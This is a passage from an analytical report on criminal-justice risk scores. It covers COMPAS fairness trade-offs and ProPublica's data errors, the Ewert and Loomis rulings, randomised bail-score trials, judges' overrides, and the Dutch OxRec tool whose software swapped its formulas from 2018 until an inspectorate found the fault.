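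Moving the cut-off does not solve the problem either. Chouldechova also found a large gap in the error rates when she counted only scores above 7 as high risk, as some critics thought ProPublica should have done.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They wanted a score to be calibrated within each group, people who will reoffend to get the same average score in both groups, and likewise people who will not. They proved that no method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, and that a method can come close only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. The proof also applies to human predictions, so a judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict, although nobody usually has the figures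 to show it.

The choice between these standards depends partly on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considered a policy of giving the maximum sentence to everyone rated high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the two groups' average sentences would differ by the gap between maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a range of two to six years and ProPublica's figures, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 4 × (0.45 − 0.23) years, or nearly eleven months, more on average than their white counterparts. If a high score led only to an offer of drug treatment, the same gap in false positive rates would matter much less, and might even favour the group with more high scores. The Wisconsin court's ban on using the score to set the length of a sentence therefore makes good sense, if judges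 observe it.

The developer's defence also depends on rearrest being an accurate measure of reoffending. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% and the 63% both partly measure policing, and equal predictive value is weaker evidence of fairness.

If a court had asked an auditor only whether COMPAS was fair, the auditor could honestly have passed or failed it on the same table, depending on the standard of fairness applied. Somebody has to tell the auditor which standard to use, preferably before the results are in. A developer left to choose will pick a measure on which its product does well. The choice is about which mistakes a society would rather make, so it belongs with a legislature, or with a judiciary prepared to defend it in public. The Wisconsin warnings don't address this choice. They mention studies that "raised questions" about minority offenders,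 without telling judges which kind of error the studies had found.

### Who checked the journalists

No one had appointed ProPublica to check COMPAS, and it had no power over the tool. It did publish its data, which allowed other people to find its mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports an error in the journalists' two-year sample. They kept some reoffenders whom they could not have followed for the full two years, but left out comparable people who had not reoffended. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%, so the predictive values in the table are also too high. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

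ProPublica had also claimed that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending. This claim has weaker support. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. According to the developer's documentation, the score was a weighted sum, so each extra year of age should have lowered it by the same amount. The researchers looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with almost no record. If the documentation was right, these scores would lie on a straight line.

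The researchers estimated that the underlying COMPAS score fell by 0.056 with each extra year of age below about 33, but by only 0.021 above 50. They argued that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score, and so had mistaken some of the effect of age for an effect of race. ProPublica's published model actually sorted defendants into three age bands. But the objection still mostly applies, because a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall into the same band, and black defendants tended to be younger.

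Rudin and colleagues could not confirm their reconstruction because only the developer had the formula. They found people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether the scores were typing errors, calculation errors or correct results. A wrongly low score endangers the public, and the defendant has no reason to report it.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) goes further and states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". That is fair for the claim that race itself raised the score, but too strong for the error rates, which held up after the data were corrected. Another outside test, *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), used the same records to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. Most of the public argument about COMPAS, which courts used across the United States, therefore relied on scores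 that one Florida sheriff's office released under an open-records law.

All these figures describe scores from 2013 and 2014. They cannot show how a later version of COMPAS performs, or how any version performs in Wisconsin.

### Strangers on the internet

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending any better than people with no training. They took 1,000 of the Broward defendants and recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving sex, age and criminal history, and guessed who would reoffend within two years. The majority vote of 20 participants was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same defendants. A simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as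 well.

*Official Response to Science Advances*, by the developer equivant, complained of serious errors. It objected that the researchers had no independent sample on which to validate their results, and that they had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. The company said that most of the 137 concern an offender's needs and play no part in the risk score. This may well be true, and it would explain why such a long questionnaire predicted no better than two facts. But the researchers could hardly have checked the number of inputs, because the company would not publish the formula.

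Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem published a more damaging criticism in 2020. When they repeated the experiment under similar conditions, they got almost the same result. But the original participants had learned after each guess whether they were right, which a judge almost never does. When the researchers removed this feedback, people did clearly worse than the statistical models. The models also did better on three other sets of data, and when participants had more information about each defendant. So the 2018 result is poor evidence that judges could do without statistics, though it is somewhat better evidence that a short formula could replace a long, secret one.

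Rudin and colleagues draw that conclusion too. They accept that COMPAS came out of years of careful research, and that companies may not do such research if competitors can copy the result. But researchers had built models from age and counts of past crimes that predicted as well as COMPAS on several datasets, including Broward County's. Some were short enough for a judge to memorise. If a public formula predicts as well, the courts gain no accuracy by accepting a secret one.

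Publishing the formula would let anyone with the defendant's file recalculate the score, so a wrong entry would be more likely to be found. It would not prevent every error. Rudin and colleagues mention a case in which a wrong entry in a transparent tool contributed to the release of a person who committed a murder while on bail.

### Ewert v. Canada

Two years after *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Canada dealt with a similar problem very differently. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He objected that nobody had shown the tools to be valid for Indigenous prisoners, not that their workings were trade secrets.

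A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the majority held that the service had breached this duty. The service had known since 2000 of concerns that its assessment tools might be less accurate for Indigenous people, but it kept using them without doing the research that would have settled the matter. Ewert did not have to prove that the tools had misjudged him, or even that the concerns were correct.

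In Wisconsin, by contrast, Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that his judge had relied on an improper factor, and the lack of a local validation study led only to another warning. The Canadian approach seems better, because a prison service has the records of thousands of offenders and can pay for a study, while a defendant has only his own file and a trial judge has little time.

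The Canadian ruling was still modest. It concerned decisions inside prisons rather than sentencing, and Ewert lost his constitutional claims, which were closer to Loomis's arguments. The court declared that the service had broken the law but did not order it to stop using the tools. The service had to do the research, and might then have to give up a tool if the results were bad enough.

### Secrecy after Loomis

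The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in June 2017, and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections continued to use COMPAS for years afterwards. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling did not require the developer, equivant, to disclose or test anything. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant announced the ruling as a unanimous decision that the state could continue to use the product.

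Some later decisions gave defendants more access to their assessments. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the defendant had seen only a summary of his assessment under the LSI-R, another widely used risk tool. The Kansas Court of Appeals held that the trial court violated due process by refusing him the full assessment, because he could not challenge answers he had not seen. The ruling gave Kansas defendants roughly the access Loomis already had, which included the answers but not necessarily the reasons for their weights.

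A New Jersey appeal court went further in *State v. Pickett* (2021), which concerned a program for analysing mixed DNA samples. The developer claimed that its source code was a trade secret. The court ordered the developer to let the defence's experts examine the code under a protective order, which forbade them to share it. That arrangement would suit risk scores very well, since it protects the developer from competitors and still lets the defence examine the code. But the New Jersey program produced evidence of guilt for a trial, where a judge must decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough to use. The Wisconsin court had pointed out that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, and had declined to assess COMPAS's reliability under any such test.

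Since 2019, an Idaho statute has required developers of risk tools for pretrial release decisions to make the data and records behind the tools public. Developers cannot claim trade secrecy to withhold this material from a defendant who asks for it. Defendants may also review the calculation of their own scores. The statute does not cover scores used at sentencing, such as the one in Loomis's case.

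## What judges do with risk scores: the bail studies

Even a public formula needs somebody to check its results, and official policies nearly always give that job to the judge. EU law will require human oversight of some court software. Researchers have tested how well judges do this job mainly at American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether an arrested person may go home before trial and on what terms. Close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions surveyed in 2019 used a risk score at this stage, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023).

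A judge who sees a risk score can err by following it when it is wrong, which is the concern behind automation bias, or by overriding it when it is right. Telling judges to distrust the software should make the first error less common but the second more common.

Counting overrides therefore does not show how well a judge checks the tool. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A judge who overrides 25 at random will on average correct 5 wrong ones and overturn 20 right ones, which leaves 35 wrong decisions, up from 20. A judge who also overrides 25 but chooses well might correct 15 and overturn 10 right ones, which leaves 15 wrong decisions.

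### Overrides in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made risk assessments compulsory in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and it rose more among those rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. These figures come from a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who told The Intercept (2020) that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

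On 1 July 2013, judges in all 120 Kentucky counties began using a newer tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor score whose development the Arnold Foundation had paid for. A year later, the foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that crime among released defendants had fallen by close to 15% while the courts were releasing more people. That may have happened, but comparing six months with an earlier period cannot separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed in Kentucky. Six months was also too short to show whether judges would drift back to their earlier habits. Stevenson wrote in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that, despite the heated argument about such tools, there was virtually no evidence on how they affected imprisonment, crime or racial disparities.

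Kentucky's judges responded to the advice that came with the score as well as to the score itself. Between 2011 and 2013, the state changed the recommendations attached to the predictions while the predictions stayed the same, and this change affected bail decisions. Judges may find it easier to release somebody when they can partly blame an official recommendation if things go badly. A well-calibrated score can come with foolish advice, so anyone who checks a tool should check its recommendations separately.

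Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Virginia had introduced a score at sentencing in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. A later study by the same economists, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from the score's recommendations and that its influence shrank over time. One would expect the opposite from automation bias, with judges checking the tool less as they got used to it.

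Among the Virginia judges, age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient sentences than the tool's advice implied, while black offenders received longer ones. Employment may be a sensible reason for leniency if the formula ignores it, but race is not a sensible reason for severity. Some unrecorded difference between the groups might explain part of the racial gap. Judges who are free to override a score can correct its errors, but they can also act on their own prejudices.

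Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison, if free, would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score.

### Nobody sees what a jailed person would have done

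It may be wrong to assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like a released defendant with the same risk score. Suppose two defendants have the same score, but one of them threatens the victim during the hearing, which the score does not take into account. The judge jails him and releases the other, who then behaves perfectly. A researcher who assumes that the jailed man would have behaved equally well will count the judge's decision as a mistake, although it was probably correct.

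Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) gives an example from D'Amour's time as a consultant on small loans. He could look up whether a borrower repaid if loan officers had approved a loan that a model would have refused, but not if they had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made. He could therefore tell whether the model was too strict, but not whether it was too generous.

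Judges also consider things other than risk. A long sentence for a low-risk offender may reflect the gravity of the crime rather than a bad prediction. This is less of a problem in places where the law allows judges at bail hearings to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which is one reason researchers like to study bail decisions.

Differences between judges provide a partial solution. If a court assigns cases at random, its lenient and strict judges should receive similar defendants. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and the strict judge releases 70. The strict judge would have jailed some of the people the lenient judge released, and the lenient judge's records give some idea of how those people behave once free. There are no records of how the 10 whom even the lenient judge jails would have behaved if released, so researchers have to try out different assumptions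 about them.

In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues applied this method to bail decisions in New York City, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount. Judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct, mostly failure to appear, at nearly the same rate as defendants with a predicted 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk defendants facing minor charges tended to go free. In a simulation, replacing judges with the researchers' algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

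These large numbers suggest that many of the overrides judges would make are mistakes, but they come from a simulation with a machine-learning model built for the study. Courts mostly use simpler scores, and judges still make the decision.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids much of the guesswork. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first such trial of a risk score in real judicial decisions, with cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. Staff calculated the PSA for every case, but supplied a printout for the hearing only if the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

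The printout gave the judge a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violence. It also showed the age and criminal history behind the scores, and a recommendation from a second formula that reflected local policy. The judge, called a commissioner in Dane County, could ignore all of it. The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires a deposit.

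Random assignment lets researchers compare hearings with and without a risk score, even though they cannot observe what the jailed defendants would have done. Suppose an experiment assigns 1,000 defendants to each group, and the judge releases 700 in each. Of those released, 140 commit a new crime in the group without the score and 120 in the group with it. Each group should contain about the same number of people who would offend if released, say 200. The judge therefore jailed 60 of them without the score and 80 with it. The other jailed defendants, 240 without the score and 220 with it, would not have committed a new crime.

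If the true number were 250 and not 200, the judge would have jailed 190 harmless people without the score and 170 with it. The difference would still be 20. The score has prevented 40 mistakes in total, 20 of each kind, whatever the true number is. In general, if both kinds of mistake count equally,

change in mistakes = 2 × (change in released people who offend) − (change in people released)

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) proved a more general version of this result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and applied it to interim data from the trial on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. The table compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which the researchers knew even when the judge did not.

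| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| Judge chose a signature bond, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Judge chose cash bail, PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |
| All cash bail decisions | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |

The judge agreed with the software about three times out of four after seeing the printout, but would have agreed 70% of the time without it, so the printout raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points. Without the left-hand column, a researcher might attribute all of the agreement to the software. The printout also left the overall share of cash bail almost unchanged.

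Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score made no significant difference to mistakes about missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. It also did not make the judge clearly better at choosing which recommendations to reject. If the judge followed more recommendations without making fewer mistakes, the extra agreement probably included wrong recommendations about as often as right ones. An overall result of zero can therefore hide cases in which the judge followed wrong scores and dropped correct objections.

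Imai and colleagues found evidence, which they called only suggestive, that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated risky.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported similar final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Yet the share of all defendants who committed a new crime before their case ended was 28% with the score and 27% without it. The paper found no significant difference in missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

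The researchers' best guess was that the score predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail hardly changed anyone's behaviour. They estimated that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a lenient decision but not under a stricter one. If that is right, even a perfect score and a perfect judge could have prevented little crime. The unchanged crime rate is therefore weaker evidence about how well the judges decided than it first appears.

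The trial has other limits. It covered one score in one county. The same judge decided cases with and without the score, and may have applied lessons from the printouts to cases that had none, which would make the measured effect too small. The lawyers on both sides also saw the printout, so the trial tested the effect of giving the score to them as well as to the judge. But the disappointing result is easier to believe because Arnold Ventures, as the foundation is now called, paid for part of the research as well as for the PSA.

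### The score without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same data to examine what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. As in D'Amour's loan example, cases are easier to assess when the software would have been stricter than the person. In the half of the trial where the judge had no score, there were 195 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge chose a signature bond, and the researchers could see how those defendants behaved. In another 89 cases, the judge imposed cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond. The researchers could not see how those defendants would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst possible results.

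Even with that uncertainty, following the PSA alone would have meant requiring cash bail from clearly more people who did not need it. The difference was especially large for non-white defendants.

Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed hearings, the evidence favoured the judge if one unnecessary demand for cash was at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongly lenient decision. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below those ratios, the data were inconclusive. The evidence did not favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Someone who thinks one violent crime is worse than ten unnecessary nights in jail could still reasonably consider the question open.

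The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama3, an open-source language model. They gave it the same facts about each defendant that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were also harsher than the judge's. However, they tested only one older model, with a short list of facts and one prompt, and the judge never saw its answers. The test is therefore weak evidence of what newer models could do with a full case file, or of how judges respond to generated text.

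### When an override is an improvement

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether judges who override a risk score do better than the score. They used the random assignment of cases among 62 judges and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, found that some judges outperformed the algorithm.

To find out why, the researchers searched case reports for facts the score had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and the advice of a pretrial officer. They trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and the extra facts improved its predictions for the better judges but worsened them for the weaker ones. The better judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state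 address did not predict misconduct particularly well.

The better judges seem to have had useful information and used it consistently. The weaker judges had access to the same kind of information but gave weight to the wrong parts of it. With only 62 judges, this evidence is suggestive at best. It still matters for any policy that treats "the judge" as a single kind of safeguard, because a defendant's protection may depend on which judge hears the case.

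*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) found large differences between judges in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The study, which did not test a risk score, covered 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates between 2020 and 2025. It examined whether a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had a pending case, could predict each magistrate's rulings.

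For 17 of the 21 magistrates, such a rule predicted at least 85% of the decisions. High accuracy was easy to achieve, because the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, and a rule that always predicted refusal would have been right that often. Before calculating the 85%, the researchers had also removed the rulings that none of their good rules could predict.

The removed rulings are more relevant to the judge's role as guardian. They made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records and police forms for a sample of these rulings. Every ruling in the sample involved a data error, an out-of-county charge missing from the data, or a detail of the case that the data did not record. A formula would have missed all of this, but a person at the hearing could take it into account. The study established that the rulings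 had an explanation, but not that they were good.

When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate gave the same ruling 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of the cases involving people aged 24 or younger. One magistrate in that pair might doubt a faulty score that would confirm what the other already thinks about young defendants.

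### Is an assisted judge safer than a machine?

Some legal scholars argue that a judge with an AI assistant may be no safer than an AI deciding alone, and possibly more dangerous. People tend to assume that a machine reasons as they do, so they look for the mistakes a person would make. The machine's errors are hardest to spot in tasks people do badly, which are often the tasks courts most want help with. People who watch a mostly reliable system also tend to pay less attention over time, and may lose the skill to do the work without it.

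The institutional argument is more troubling. A court that wanted software to jail people by itself would need a legal basis and presumably strong evidence that the software worked. But if a judge signs the decision, the court may accept a tool that would never have met that standard. The judge then takes the blame for a mistake that no one could reasonably have expected them to notice.

Much of the evidence about attention and skill comes from pilots, drivers and doctors. The bail studies don't show judges deferring to the software's scores, and in Kentucky and Virginia the scores' influence fell over time. The studies fit the argument about institutions better. Kentucky gave the PSA to judges in every county on the same day, when, according to Stevenson, hardly anyone had studied what such tools do in practice.

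The usual reply is that judges have information the tool lacks. In Dane County, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The PSA had none of this, and following it alone would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. This is good evidence for the reply, at least when the tool is a short formula.

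It is weaker evidence for a partnership, because the judge did no better with the PSA than without it. In the studies of face matching that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses, people with help from an AI never did better than the AI alone. Lay participants in a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen predicted reoffending more accurately with a score than without one, but less accurately than the score alone. In both tasks, people had little or no information that the machine did not have.

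Together, these results suggest that human review helps when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks and uses it well. A judge may meet that condition after hearing the parties, but not after reading only the tool's summary of the file.

### Would a judge notice a faulty score?

The Dane County trial and the studies of Kentucky and Virginia examined how judges responded to tools in ordinary use. None of them tested whether judges would notice a score that researchers had deliberately made wrong, which is the most important question for anyone checking these tools. Researchers did not run that test because the defendants were real and a false score could have put one in jail.

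Experiments outside the courts can more safely test whether people follow wrong advice, which an override rate does not measure. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, participants checked medications with help from an AI that sometimes gave bad advice. Bad advice lowered their accuracy when the AI did not indicate how sure it was. Showing the AI's uncertainty protected them against bad advice to approve the wrong medication. Only 30 people completed the experiment and none were judges, so it is not reliable evidence for courts.

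The closest evidence on whether judges notice when a tool predicts poorly comes, by accident, from the Dane County trial. The PSA distinguished poorly between defendants there, as people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The commissioners still moved towards the tool's recommendations when they saw them, so they do not seem to have noticed how weak its predictions were.

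The comparison may make the score look worse than it was, because it included only defendants who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners kept the most dangerous high scorers in jail, those released would look safer than their scores implied. Danser and colleagues present the score's poor performance as a likely but not certain explanation.

Blaming the commissioners would be unfair, because they saw one defendant at a time, while the researchers compared outcomes across the whole trial after a two-year follow-up. The commissioners were much better placed to notice a wrong age or a conviction that belonged to someone else, because the printout listed the facts behind each score. The published results do not show how often they, or the defence lawyers who saw the same printout, caught such errors. A test with errors planted in closed files could measure this without risk to any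 defendant.

Green has proposed that governments move from human oversight to institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to publish a justification, with evidence that the human review it relies on actually works. An agency could still write a clever justification for a bad tool, but outsiders could examine it.

Dane County came close to this standard when it withheld the PSA from half of its hearings for about two and a half years so that researchers could measure the tool's effect. Kentucky's 120 counties all started using the tool on the same day, so researchers had no courts without it for comparison.

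## OxRec: a faulty score in Dutch probation reports, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 the Dutch probation service began using OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in its reports on suspects and offenders. The service's software applied the wrong formulas from the start. This accidentally tested whether anyone would notice false risk scores sent to real courts, which no researcher would do on purpose. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the inspectorate for the Dutch justice system, found the fault in 2025 when it examined the code. It published its findings on 12 February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

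### From thirteen facts to the courtroom

The probation service consists of three organisations, one of them part of the Salvation Army and another specialising in addiction. They advise prosecutors and judges on a person's circumstances, the risk of reoffending, and conditions that might lower that risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places.

OxRec estimates the risk of reoffending from thirteen facts: sex, age, time in detention, whether the offence was violent, any earlier violent offence, marital status, education, employment, income, a score for the neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each fact raises or lowers a total. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula then turns the total into the chance of reoffending within one year and within two.

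The tool also gives a risk class. For reoffending of any kind, which the inspectorate calls general reoffending, a chance below 30% is "low", 30% to 50% is "medium" and above 50% is "high". For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

A probation officer first collects information about the person, such as their work, housing and attitude, and then must complete OxRec. The software copies the percentage and the class into the report, and the officer must immediately enter their own final judgement. Officers may depart from the score if they give reasons. The prosecutor can use the report to decide what sentence to demand, and the judge can use it to choose one. Officers ran OxRec about 44,000 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The inspectorate found its scores in 97 published rulings, but Dutch courts publish only some rulings.

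### The swapped formulas

OxRec has one formula for people in detention and another for everyone else, including many suspects. The probation service's software swapped the two formulas, so scores were too low for people in detention and too high for everyone else.

An invented example shows the effect. OxRec is a Cox model, a standard statistical method for estimating how soon an event will happen. Such a model usually calculates

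risk = 1 − S^(e^x)

where x is the person's total and S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in the period. Suppose S is 0.6 for prisoners and 0.7 for others, and that a prisoner and a suspect both have a total of 0.4. The prisoner's risk is 1 − 0.6^1.49 = 53%, which is high. The suspect's is 1 − 0.7^1.49 = 41%, which is medium. If the software swaps the formulas, the prisoner becomes a medium risk and the suspect a high one. Nothing in either report would look odd.

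The software also had a second fault: it classified prisoners who had served less than six months as people who had not been in prison. Because the two formulas were swapped, these prisoners still got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

The third fault was in the weight for drug misuse in general reoffending, which should have been 0.571 but was 0.512 in the software. In a Cox model, the correct weight multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^0.571, or about 1.77, and the wrong one by about 1.67. If the prisoner in the example misused drugs, this error alone would lower the 53% to about 51%. The error was small compared with the swap, but it always lowered the estimated risk for drug users.

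### A model of Swedish prisoners

OxRec would have had other problems even if it had been programmed correctly. Researchers at Oxford had built the model from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch probation service used it in 2025 on a group that included unconvicted suspects.

The service asked the developers to validate OxRec before adopting it. The developers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012 and found that it greatly overestimated the risk. They lowered everyone's predictions by the same factor so that the average matched the observed rate, but kept the weights from the Swedish data. This correction doesn't change how people rank against each other. If drug misuse matters less in the Netherlands than in Sweden, drug users will still score too high compared with others. The AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people, was 0.75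 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Netherlands, which is similar to the AUCs of American pretrial tools.

The Dutch version also defined eleven of the thirteen facts differently. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children, so they applied a weight estimated for people with paid work to some people without it.

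The Dutch version left out two inputs from the original model: migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The probation service excluded migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would violate the Dutch constitution. The developers gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for migrants, matching the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background, instead of estimating a new model without that input. The Dutch validation data did not record severe mental illness, so the calculation assumed that nobody had it. The probation service kept that assumption in daily use, and officers had nowhere to record a client's psychosis.

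Leaving a fact out can be sensible, but it changes what the other weights should be. If people with psychosis also misuse drugs more often, a model without psychosis should give drug misuse a somewhat larger weight to compensate for part of the omission. Neither the developers nor the probation service had the weights recalculated, although the developers could have used the Dutch validation data and the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018.

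The remaining problem was OxRec's use of income and neighbourhood. In 2020 Professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. Members of parliament asked Dekker (2020), the minister for legal protection, whether anyone had tested for this. According to the inspectorate, he answered that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status and not by origin. Neither he nor the probation service explained why a score that selected by socio-economic status could not also select by origin.

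The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both facts as likely proxies for race or nationality. A risk tool may use them only under strict conditions, including evidence that they substantially improve its predictions. The probation service had never compared OxRec with and without them. It had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average, but such a small effect makes it hard to argue that the tool needs the score.

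In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a written exchange with the justice ministry, the MP Coenradie raised the opposite concern, that dropping such facts could make the predictions less realistic. State Secretary Van Bruggen agreed that it could. This may be true of income, whose effect nobody had measured. The inspectorate found that OxRec could lead to discrimination and that this risk was not properly justified, but it did not measure whether the tool discriminated in practice.

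### A quarter, 21% or 6%

The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), reported that about a quarter of the advice had a wrong risk estimate. The full report gives different figures. The inspectorate created every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each with both the intended model and the probation service's version.

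| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same class as the intended model | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Class too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Class too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The probability was always at least slightly wrong, so the inspectorate could say that OxRec had never predicted correctly. The class was wrong for about 21% of combinations for general reoffending and 6% for violent reoffending. The violence score had fewer errors because its two formulas were more alike.

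"About a quarter" may be 21% rounded up, or it could mean the share with at least one wrong class. That share is between 21%, if every error in the violence class coincided with an error in the general class, and 27%, if none did.

The 21% is a share of possible people, and the simulation counted a very unusual combination of answers as heavily as a common one. It therefore doesn't establish that about 9,000 of the 44,000 reports a year had the wrong class for general reoffending. The real share could be 5% if the wrong classes mostly affected rare combinations, or 40% if they affected common ones. The simulation probably gave long-serving prisoners, whose risk the swap understated, far more weight than they have in actual reports, because three of the four options for time in detention are six months or longer.

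The benchmark included migration background, so part of the 21% comes from comparing the scores with a version that the Dutch service could not lawfully have used. The inspectorate also compared one formula with another, not with whether people later reoffended. A score that differs from the intended model's is probably less accurate on average, but in some cases it may have been more accurate by chance.

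These distinctions disappeared in the political debate. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), Struijs asked about the figure of a quarter, and Van Bruggen replied that OxRec would have given a different class in about 21% and 6% "of the cases". The inspectorate had not counted real cases, nor had it examined how often a wrong score changed an officer's advice or how many rulings it affected.

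### Why nobody noticed

No single person or committee was responsible for OxRec. The developers were in Oxford, knowledge of the tool was spread across the three probation organisations, and their directors made decisions about it based on occasional advice. They had no schedule for revalidating it. The validation before 2018 could not have revealed the swap, because it tested the model before the service began using its own software.

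Someone could have caught the fault with a simple check, by inventing a prisoner serving a year, calculating the risk by hand from the published formula and comparing it with the result on the screen. The inspectorate found that there were too few software tests to catch it. Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate told the broadcaster NOS that nobody checked the systems and that the probation service lacked the expertise to use them responsibly, according to Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*.

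Probation officers were the most likely to sense that a score was wrong, because they had met the person being scored. But they saw the score without the weights, so they couldn't tell which facts had produced it. They also seldom learned whether the person had reoffended.

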